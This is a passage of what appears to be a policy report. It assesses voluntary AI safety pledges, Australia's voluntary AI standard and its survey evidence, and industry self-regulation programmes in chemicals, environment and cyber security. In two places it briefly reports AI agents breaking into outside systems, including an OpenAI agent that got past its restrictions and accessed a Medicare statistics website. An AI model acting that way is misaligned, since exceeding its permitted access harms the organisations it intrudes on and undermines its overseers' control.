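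However, OpenAI has made at least one decision of the sort the Seoul commitments called for. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that in late September 2026 OpenAI announced it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Withholding a finished model is about as costly a safety decision as a developer can make. But OpenAI did so during a public scandal over AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave it plenty of reasons to hold back besides its 2024 commitment.

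Several groups now score AI companies regularly. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators across six areas of company practice, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on subjects ranging from the data and computing power behind a model to its effects on society. If its questions stay the same, an annual index should eventually make it easier to detect a decline that a single study like Wang and colleagues' would miss. Such indexes still depend on what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues note that nearly all such exercises have run into this limit, and that nearly all have found large differences between companies. These differences are useful to know about, because if one developer can publish its safety evaluations and stay in business, a competitor has a harder time arguing that this is impossible.

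### The pledges of late 2026

By September 2026 some company leaders were arguing that voluntary restraint was not enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that developers needed to slow down until safeguards caught up, and that regulating every American frontier AI company was the most effective way to do this. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. This is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause, because a rule that applies to every developer removes the disadvantage of slowing down before competitors do.

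On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary pledge, a one-page accord that Trump described as "morally binding". Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent board members oversee all this.

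On paper, the last two layers address weaknesses that SaferAI had found in the frameworks. But in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government objects that the companies merely "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and that the word "will" appears only where they agree to meet regularly. This is slightly unfair, since the text also describes each company as "committed to doing this", but the text sets no date and no consequence for failing. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall similarly complained to the BBC that the accord lets companies define safety on their own terms.

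The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed six weeks later, on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies signed, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, along with six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

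ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agreement's contents. Developers promised to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to have a means of shutting them down. The signatories also agreed to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, and to publish evaluation results, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Governments undertook to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage.

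The repository is the most promising part. If it works, researchers will be able to compare models directly instead of searching company websites, and missing entries will be conspicuous. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. A company could also easily describe an embarrassing result as sensitive, unless the signatories agree on who decides what is sensitive. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text itself, but argued in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that it "will never work" without regulators to follow it up, because earlier promises had not worked.

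Mistral has now promised to disclose more, but METR listed it among the companies that had published no safety framework after the Seoul summit, so its signature is a reason for caution.

It is far too early to judge either pledge by results, but investigators could prepare by recording which evaluations Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish now, then doing the same in a year. Because Google and Meta are outside the agreement, investigators could compare large developers that joined with large developers that didn't, which they could not do at Seoul. The comparison would be rough because there are only a few companies, all four signed the September accord, and California now requires large developers to publish frameworks whatever they have signed.

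### New practice or existing intentions

One view of these pledges is that they mostly recorded what the leading companies had already decided to do. The strongest evidence is that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind predate Seoul. The early White House signatories may be a similar case. Anthropic's reversal also fits this view. The company dropped its promise to pause when it no longer thought pausing was a good idea, and the Seoul commitment did not visibly prevent this.

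The opposing view is that the pledges spread a practice that barely existed. In the summer of 2023 no AI company had published a safety framework, and by the end of 2025 twelve had. Besides the three that published early, the twelve include companies as different as Amazon, the South Korean internet firm Naver and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Several published in the last days before the Paris summit, which they probably would not all have done without a deadline. Governments may have influenced even the three early frameworks. OpenAI says it published its framework after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, though this does not prove that the summit prompted it.

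Some companies signed the pledge at Seoul but published nothing. They evidently had no settled plan when they signed, and the pledge did not lead them to make one. This is some evidence against both the view that pledges record existing plans and the view that they prompt new ones.

The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to publish frameworks, or to publish them sooner. The effect was most likely concentrated among developers that cared about their standing with governments but had not yet written a policy. It was small for the leading developers, which already had policies, and for the eight companies that never properly complied. The evidence that the commitments changed what happens inside companies is much weaker. Claude Opus 4 is the best-documented case of a framework altering a launch, but Anthropic had that framework before Seoul.

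There is too little evidence to say that the White House commitments changed companies' behaviour. Some of the practices they covered were new, such as the agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for testing. But those agreements came from negotiations with the government in 2024, and the companies might have reached them without signing the commitments in 2023.

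Records of AI developers' budget requests and release decisions could reveal more about whether they kept their commitments than further scoring of public documents, but none of the pledges requires developers to show those records to anyone.

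## What happened to business and supplier practice under Australia's voluntary standard

The White House and Seoul commitments were promises by AI developers. In September 2024 the Australian Government instead published a voluntary standard mainly for organisations that use AI, and expected those organisations to hold their suppliers to it by contract. Surveys from before and after suggest that AI practice in Australian organisations barely changed in the first eight months, and that few buyers checked what their suppliers told them.

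### Ten guardrails, written mainly for buyers

Under the ten guardrails of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), an organisation should:

1. make people accountable for its use of AI and publish how this works
2. set up a process for finding and reducing risks
3. protect its AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data
4. test systems before using them and monitor them afterwards
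5. make sure people can intervene in what a system does
6. tell people when AI is involved in a decision, a conversation or a piece of content
7. give those affected a way to challenge the use of AI or its results
8. share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain
9. keep records that would let an outsider check compliance
10. consult the people its AI affects, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

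According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, an organisation must follow all ten guardrails to fully adopt the standard.

The department focused on deployers because it had heard during consultation that they needed guidance most, and it left detailed guidance for developers to the next version. To reach suppliers in the meantime, it added purchasing advice to the guardrails. For guardrail 2, a buyer should find out how the supplier manages risk, get enough information to do its own risk assessment, and write the agreed process into the contract. The housing agency would ask the software firm how it checks for errors in the way the software ranks repairs and which errors it has found, then write those checks into the contract.

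The department wrote that this advice "will ensure" that suppliers and developers follow the guardrails, which was far too confident. A supplier comes under pressure only if its customer adopts the standard, asks for the information, gets the term into the contract and later checks that the supplier complies.

### The mandatory guardrails

Alongside the standard, the government consulted on ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. The first nine closely matched the voluntary ones. The tenth would have required organisations to demonstrate their compliance through conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a system meets the rules. The voluntary standard left this out and had a guardrail on consulting affected people instead. The department hoped that better records and testing would prepare firms for conformity assessments later.

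The proposal gave businesses a reason to adopt the voluntary standard early. The department presented the standard as a guide to what future legislation might require, so early adopters could expect to save work later.

That reason weakened during 2025. Ed Husic, the minister behind the proposal, had left the industry portfolio, and in August his successor, Tim Ayres, told a technology conference that regulation "requires precision" and that the government would take its time (Startup Daily, 2025). On 2 December the government released its National AI Plan. The law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* explains that the government would not introduce a standalone AI Act or make the proposed guardrails mandatory. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote both that the government had "dumped" the guardrails and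 that it had paused work on them.

By then the voluntary standard also had a successor, the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which the department's National AI Centre published on 21 October 2025. It has six practices instead of ten guardrails: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control.

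It is not entirely clear whether the old standard still applies. The department says the new guidance "evolves" it, and has left the old text online. The research firm Fifth Quadrant says the guidance replaced the guardrails, while Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia's AI Future* (2026) still listed both documents as operative in August 2026. The uncertainty matters little to a firm looking for advice, but if a contract requires a supplier to follow "the Australian Government's AI safety standard", the parties could now argue about which text they meant.

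### A survey from before and after the standard

Fifth Quadrant's Responsible AI Index, sponsored by the National AI Centre, is the nearest thing to a before-and-after measure of the standard. For each edition, the firm surveys more than 400 people who help decide AI strategy at Australian organisations that have at least 20 employees and already use AI or are introducing it.

Fifth Quadrant's two surveys are well timed for comparing practice before and after the government published the standard. Fieldwork for the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) ran from 11 March to 22 April 2024, more than four months before publication. Fieldwork for the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) ran from 2 April to 5 May 2025, about seven to eight months after publication.

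Respondents go through a list of practices, such as testing systems regularly or setting up an AI risk committee. An organisation gets two points for a practice it has implemented, one for a practice it plans to implement and none otherwise. Fifth Quadrant sorts the practices into five areas: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, and explaining decisions so that people can contest them. It converts the points in each area to a score out of 20 and adds the five scores for a total out of 100.

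Because plans earn half marks, an organisation that plans to adopt every practice but has implemented none scores 50, which is enough for Fifth Quadrant to label it "Implementing" (50 to 69). The areas count equally although they contain different numbers of practices, so in 2025 a practice was worth 3.3 points if it concerned explaining decisions and 1.5 if it concerned accountability.

The mean score was 44 among 413 respondents in 2024 and 43 among 418 in 2025. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because Fifth Quadrant expanded its list from 38 practices to 45 to match the new standard. If the added practices were less common than the old ones, the mean could have fallen even if no organisation had cut back on its practices.

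However, all 38 of the original practices appear again in the 2025 results, a few with slightly different wording. Sixteen became more common, sixteen less common, and six stayed the same. On average, 31.5% of organisations had implemented each practice in 2024 and 31.9% in 2025, so the change of questionnaire did not hide a large improvement.

The share of organisations using tools to reduce bias rose from 28% to 39%, and the share with an AI risk or governance committee rose from 26% to 33%. But the share that required training for people who develop or deploy AI fell from 29% to 24%, and the share that told customers, staff and others about their use of AI fell from 46% to 41%. With samples of this size, any one result could easily move five or six points by chance, and a few of the 38 practices would be expected to move more.

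### How many organisations adopted the standard

About a third of respondents in 2025 said their organisation had the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in place. That would be fast progress for a document less than eight months old, and some respondents probably overstated their adoption. Guardrail 1 starts with assigning responsibility for AI, yet only 25% of all organisations had clearly designated roles for its responsible use. Even if all of those organisations were among the third that reported having the standard in place, about a quarter of that group had not taken this basic step.

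Fifth Quadrant argues that standards lead to better planning. It found that 95% of organisations with an AI standard or guideline had an AI strategy, against 83% of those without. But only 26 organisations had no standard or guideline, so the gap amounts to about three organisations in that group. Organisations that already plan carefully are also likely to write a strategy and adopt a standard, even if neither leads to the other.

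Comparing how adopters' and non-adopters' practices changed between 2024 and 2025 would be more informative, but Fifth Quadrant would have to interview the same organisations each time. Its samples come from an online panel, and their make-up changed between the two years. The share of respondents from Victoria and Tasmania rose from 24% to 37%. Among organisations already using AI, the share with at least four years' experience fell from 31% to 21%. Experienced users scored 54 on average in 2025 and newer ones 42, so the fall in the share of experienced users alone would have lowered the users' average by about one point, as much as the whole fall in the Index.

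The standard may therefore have helped, with newcomers to AI masking the benefit. They could easily have hidden a modest effect, but a large one would have been harder to hide, since even a five-point increase in the mean would probably have shown up.

Earlier editions give only limited evidence of whether practice was already improving before 2024. The first, from 2021, also covered more than 400 organisations, and Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched* reports that it rated only 8% of them "mature". But Fifth Quadrant changed its scoring method in 2024, so most older results can't be compared with newer ones. It could track a few practices back to 2022, and found increases of 11% to 13% in some that concerned safety, fairness and explaining decisions. That growth came before the standard existed, so even if practice had improved in 2025, the standard might not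 have been the cause.

### What buyers asked of their suppliers

The department's plan for reaching suppliers depended on buyers, but in the 2025 Index only 21% of respondents said they had assessed a vendor's performance claims when planning to use third-party AI or AI whose inner workings they could not fully see. This was the least common of the 45 practices, as it had been of the 38 in 2024.

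Between the surveys, the share of organisations using AI systems from outside vendors rose from 62% to 67%, while the share that had assessed a vendor's claims rose from 18% to 21%. Even if every organisation that had assessed claims was also a buyer, fewer than a third of buyers had done so by the later survey, and that proportion had hardly increased since the earlier one.

Even among organisations that scored 70 or above, only half had assessed vendors' claims, although 90% had an AI risk or governance committee. Among those that scored between 50 and 69, 28% had assessed vendors' claims.

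None of the 45 practices in the Index concerns contract terms, so the Index does not measure how many buyers took the department's advice to write the guardrails into their agreements. Checking a vendor's claims is a separate step, since a buyer could test a product thoroughly and still sign the vendor's usual terms, or include a strict clause without testing the product. But a buyer that has never examined a supplier's claims is poorly placed to decide what the contract should require, or to notice when the supplier falls short.

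The survey's questions about sharing information come closest to measuring suppliers' own conduct. In 2025, 29% of organisations had disclosed the sources of their models, data or algorithms to customers, suppliers and others. The share that had reported security vulnerabilities in AI systems fell from 31% to 28%, and the share that had shared information on safe practice from 30% to 27%. These figures combine companies that sell AI with companies that only use it, and changes this small could be due to chance. They do not show that organisations had begun to share more information along the supply chain.

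Many respondents said they intended to do better, and 63% rated greater transparency across the AI supply chain as a high or very high priority for the following year.

### Confidence and actual controls

Fifth Quadrant also asked respondents to rate their organisation's performance on most of the guardrails, though not on supply-chain transparency. The widest gap between confidence and practice was on human oversight. While 58% were highly confident that people could control their AI systems or intervene when something went wrong, only 23% had put in place specific controls for systems that learn or act autonomously.

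That 35-point gap depends partly on which practice Fifth Quadrant chose for the comparison. It also asked whether organisations had a way for people to intervene in AI decisions, which is much closer to what respondents had rated themselves on. On that question 37% said yes, which reduces the gap to 21 points. Many organisations were still more confident than their answers justified. The share with specific controls was 23% in both years, even though more organisations were using AI in the second.

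Nearly 250 organisations later scored themselves with an online version of the Index. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports an average of 44 and takes its closeness to the survey's 43 as a sign that the figure fairly reflects the country as a whole.

| | 2024 survey | 2025 survey | Online self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 100 | 44 | 43 | 44 |
| Organisations scoring below 25 | 16% | 17% | 31% |
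| Organisations scoring 70 or above | 8% | 12% | 21% |
| Discussed responsible AI with business leaders | 25% | 28% | 53% |
| Have an AI risk or governance committee | 26% | 33% | 45% |
| Reviewed data and algorithms for bias | 35% | 41% | 32% |
| Have specific controls for autonomous systems | 23% | 23% | 17% |
| Offer recourse to members of the public harmed by AI | 30% | 30% | 21% |

The organisations that used the online tool were far more likely than those in the surveys to score very low or very high, but the two groups happened to have the same average. The tool's users had chosen to take the test, perhaps because they were proud of their practices or worried about them. Neither group was representative, so the matching averages do not confirm each other.

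The self-assessment does support one finding from the survey: organisations more often set up committees and talk to leaders than build controls for a system already in use. Only 20% had robust ways to detect unintended consequences or a decline in a system's performance after launch. A firm may reasonably start with a committee, which is easier to set up than controls, but if the repair software ranks a tenant's gas leak last, somebody needs to notice the error that day.

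All these figures are self-reported by executives, and nobody checked them against test logs or contracts. Seven or eight months is also a short time for a standard to affect purchasing, because many existing contracts would not have come up for renewal. But the 2025 survey ran while the government was still publicly considering mandatory guardrails, so organisations had more reason to prepare than they did after December. If the standard had little effect on them then, its successor may not have much more without the prospect of a law.

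### The case for simpler guidance and the case for binding rules

The government argued that shorter guidance was needed because smaller businesses could not easily use what existed. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation that the National AI Centre engaged in July 2025 to help write the six practices, says that these businesses wanted accessible advice on using AI safely and often had to improvise. The department acknowledged that some of the standard's language was technical, because it had matched the wording to international standards. The National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of at least 400 small and medium-sized businesses, concludes that they need practical help suited to the stage they have reached.

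The Index gives this argument some support. Organisations with 20 to 99 employees had implemented 13 practices on average in 2025, compared with 16 for those with 1,000 or more. A small firm with no compliance staff is more likely to work through six practices than ten guardrails with dozens of sub-clauses. But a simpler standard is unlikely to solve the problem with suppliers. Half of the highest-scoring organisations, many of them large and experienced, had not assessed their vendors' claims, and they could presumably have understood the standard.

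The government made a separate argument against a general AI law in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan. It said that existing laws mostly apply whatever technology a business uses, and that regulators who already know their industries are best placed to enforce them. A Treasury review had found that consumers have the same strong protections when they buy AI products as when they buy anything else. The government planned to explain how existing laws apply, fix particular gaps and set up an AI Safety Institute to advise regulators. It promised it would "not hesitate to intervene" if this proved insufficient.

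Critics doubted that existing laws were enough. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision not to mandate the guardrails a "major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* The Greens senator David Shoebridge said that Australians deserved real protections instead of "glib assurances" about old laws, as quoted in Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* points out that the plan did not explain how privacy, discrimination and consumer protection laws would apply to AI in areas such as records management and business analytics. In the same article, Malcolm Thatcher, a digital risk specialist, argued that the lack of an AI-specific framework left organisations exposed.

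The Index does not settle this dispute, because it has no data on how organisations behave under a binding rule. But it weakens the idea that published guidance would be enough to make buyers question their suppliers. Existing law does little to make them do so either, because the consumer law on false claims does not require a buyer to check a claim before relying on it.

### The return to mandatory rules in 2026

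Seven months after the National AI Plan, the government changed course. In his speech *AI in Australia's interests* on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory", with legislation planned for early 2027. He also created an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the work. Most of the speech's specific commitments concerned data centres' use of power and water, and artists' control over their work. He said little about how businesses should test or oversee the AI they buy.

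An incident involving OpenAI then brought safety into the plan. In June, an AI agent that OpenAI was developing got past its restrictions and broke into a website holding statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day.

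On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies, meaning those with the most advanced models, and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
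- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated rules as the technology changes.

Companies that broke the rules would face "significant penalties". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One was to consider making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

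The OpenAI case is good evidence for a duty to report incidents, because the company had information the government needed and about three months went by. It is weaker evidence about the ordinary businesses that the 2024 standard addressed. The abandoned guardrails would have applied to high-risk uses of AI by many kinds of organisation, whereas the November proposal covers only companies with the most advanced models. The government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or a definition of which companies would be covered.

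If the proposal becomes law in this form, the company that trained the model inside the repair-ranking software might have to let the AI Safety Institute test the model, but the software firm almost certainly would not have to allow testing. The software firm's AI-specific duties to the housing agency would still be whatever the agency had negotiated into the contract.

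## What voluntary programmes in other industries achieved

The Australian survey measured the effects of a standard that was only eight months old. Programmes in the chemical industry, environmental management and cyber security have run for much longer. US law also required many of the companies involved to report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined a programme, so researchers could compare what members and non-members did. Members often did no better than other firms, and adding outside auditors did not always help.

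### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

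Responsible Care had six codes listing more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing waste and releases, but each set its own targets. They assessed their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result. Antitrust rules limit how far competitors can punish each other, so the association relied mostly on advice and embarrassment. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements.

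King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported releases by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. In one set of estimates, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between plants and between firms, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Neither method gave any sign that members improved faster.

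The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members improved faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing the attention of campaigners and others to them.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account more thoroughly for firms choosing whether to join. They used circumstances that affect a firm's decision but should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, pressure from local regulators on a Dow plant in New Jersey gives Dow more reason to join Responsible Care, but it should not by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

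Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out between three and four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain. In an earlier draft with a smaller sample, they found no reduction in pollution per employee, and only some of their calculations showed an increase, of 7–9%. Members fairly clearly did not cut pollution more than other firms, but the evidence that joining made them pollute more is weaker.

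The same researchers found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save about $180 million a year. The codes may have worked better on accidents because an explosion damages the company's own plant and gets into the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm neighbours, who may never notice.

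### Adding outside auditors to Responsible Care

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member's management system. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. The change lets researchers test the effect of outside auditing within a single programme.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes at 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) applied the same method to 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit,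 but neither provides evidence that auditors made the programme effective.

One likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had a management system and was making progress, but the programme set no level of emissions that it had to reach. Government rules had also come to cover much of what the programme did, which may have left little for auditors to improve. In a 2013 draft of their study, Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that these rules covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, compared with 13% in 1988.

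### ISO 14001 and compliance with pollution law

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, published in 1996. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the later standard for AI, it concerns how an organisation manages itself and sets no limit on the harm its activities cause. A facility has to review its environmental practices, assign responsibilities, carry out an action plan and have a way to correct problems. Firms can declare their own conformity, but certification involves an outside audit every year. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) reports that setting up a system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

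Potoski and Prakash compared 151 US facilities certified to ISO 14001 with 3,558 uncertified ones, all regulated under clean air laws. They measured the share of time in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent out of compliance. Certified facilities averaged 11.4% and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for past compliance, size, inspections, state policies and the factors that lead facilities to seek certification, they estimated that ISO 14001 reduced time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points. They describe this as about 25 days a year, though 7.7% of a year is 28 days.

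Nearly all of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment, which implies that certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without certification, far more than uncertified ones. This is plausible because facilities with patchy records were more likely to seek certification than those with perfect ones. But if the adjustment doesn't correctly account for why facilities joined, the true effect could be much smaller.

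Later studies that measured pollution had conflicting results. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, Michael Toffel found larger emission cuts at certified facilities, while Andrew King and others found no correlation between certification and emission cuts. The air rules that Potoski and Prakash studied mostly governed equipment, reporting and record-keeping, so a facility could comply with them more often without polluting less.

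Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits discouraged firms from shirking, while the management system caught violations caused by ignorance of the rules. They had no direct evidence for either explanation. The first is harder to accept because the association behind Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, auditors included, and saw no measurable improvement.

### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

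Regulatory surveillance may be part of the explanation. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied data from 1993 to 2003 on US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance.

Firms were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is compatible with the finding on surveillance. A firm that makes a promise to avoid sanctions has little reason to keep it once the threat passes, whereas a firm that expects regular inspections has a continuing reason to comply.

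Short and Toffel found that facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. By contrast, Potoski and Prakash estimated that ISO 14001 had an effect of 6.5 percentage points among facilities with perfect records and 7.7 across the full sample, so facilities with worse records seem to have gained more. The two studies measured different kinds of commitment, and the gap between Potoski and Prakash's estimates is small. Still, a buyer should look at a supplier's record before relying on its promise to check itself. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

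### Britain's device code and the law that followed

In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the security of internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers. Among other things, it asked manufacturers to give the public a way to report security flaws. Trusted Computing Group's *Regulatory Reflections* explains that the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, passed in 2022, built on this code. Since 29 April 2024, the Act has required manufacturers selling in Britain to provide a contact point for reporting flaws, follow rules on passwords, and state how long they will provide security updates.

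Researchers at the security firm Copper Horse have worked with the IoT (internet of things) Security Foundation, an industry body, since 2018 to check whether manufacturers around the world have such a contact point. Anyone can look for one on a manufacturer's website, so the results do not depend on self-reporting by companies.

| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | Position in British law |
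|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Voluntary code published |
| 2019 | 13.3% | Voluntary |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Voluntary |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Law passed but not yet in force |
| 2024 | 35.6% | In force from 29 April |
| 2025 | 40.5% | In force |

The first two figures cover the same 330 companies, according to IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020). The Internet of All Things reported that almost four in five manufacturers still had no readily detectable policy by 2021. Progress was slow even though a company needs little more to start than a web page and someone to read the messages.

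The share of consumer IoT manufacturers with a vulnerability disclosure policy grew by about 4 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2021, and by about 8 points a year between 2023 and 2025. Comparing these periods avoids a break in the series at the 2023 report, for which the IoT Security Foundation (2023) added 121 manufacturers. Over 95% of them had no policy, so that year's figure makes progress before the law look slower than it was. Rowe reported in *Consumer IoT product vulnerability disclosure* that the sharpest rise came the following year, when the law took effect and the share reached 35.6%.

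The timing suggests that the law sped up the adoption of disclosure policies. Its effect could be larger than the table shows, because the global sample includes manufacturers that may sell nothing in Britain. Moor (2026), the foundation's managing director, reports that every manufacturer whose products the researchers checked at three UK retailers had a disclosure policy, and attributes this partly to the law. But large shops tend to stock established brands, which would have been more likely to have a policy anyway.

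The period before 2024 also does not clearly show what a voluntary code can do alone, because manufacturers knew by 2022 at the latest that a law was coming, and some probably acted early. Before the law took effect, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey of manufacturers, described in *Cyber security of consumer IoT*. The survey could have provided a better baseline, but *Cyber security of consumer IoT Infographic Summary of manufacturer survey* notes that far fewer manufacturers took part than expected, and those that did reported on their own compliance.

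A contact point also does not show that anyone fixes the reported flaws. In 2025, 199 of 491 manufacturers had a disclosure process, but only 27.7% passed a fuller test of its contents, according to IoT Insider. The IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (2024) lists makers of security products among the laggards.

### Cyber Essentials

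Cyber Essentials is a British certification scheme for organisations' own computer systems. Since 2014 it has set out basic protections against common attacks, including firewalls, software updates and control over who can access what. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the systems.

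The scheme is voluntary for most organisations, but since 2014 central government has required certification from suppliers on certain contracts, such as those that involve handling personal information. Elsewhere, uptake has been low. The government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* found that only about 3% of businesses said they held the certificate, more than ten years after the scheme began.

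DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) was favourable, with about four in five users confident that the scheme's controls protected them against common attacks from the internet. On actual losses, the government cites insurance data showing 92% fewer claims from organisations with the controls in place. But careful organisations are probably more likely to get certified, so certification may not account for the whole difference.

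A more useful test would compare firms that got certified only because a contract required it with similar firms that never bid for government work. If the firms required to certify also suffered fewer attacks, a buyer could be more confident that requiring a certificate improves security rather than just selecting suppliers that were already secure.

### Whether reading an ethics code changes decisions

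All these programmes assume that written rules eventually affect what individual employees do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this directly in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The ACM, or Association for Computing Machinery, is a professional body for computing.

The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and showed the code of ethics to some of them. They then asked everyone how they would respond to 11 ethical dilemmas at work. They found no evidence that seeing the code changed people's decisions.

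The experiment avoids the main weakness of the industry studies, because participants did not choose whether to see the code. It is also narrower, because they answered questions about imaginary situations shortly after reading the code once, and their employers had not trained them on it or told them to follow it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that handing developers a document does little, but it didn't test what happens when a manager refuses to release software until a developer has followed the document.

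### Which features went with real change

Attention from regulators is the factor with the most consistent support. In Short and Toffel's study, it made firms more likely to keep their promises, and the facilities in Potoski and Prakash's study were all subject to clean air laws that inspectors already enforced.

The American nuclear power industry has a safety programme backed by a regulator. Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that assesses its members' plants, and concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox note that the institute had twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry also had few companies and little economic competition, which may explain some of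 the programme's success.

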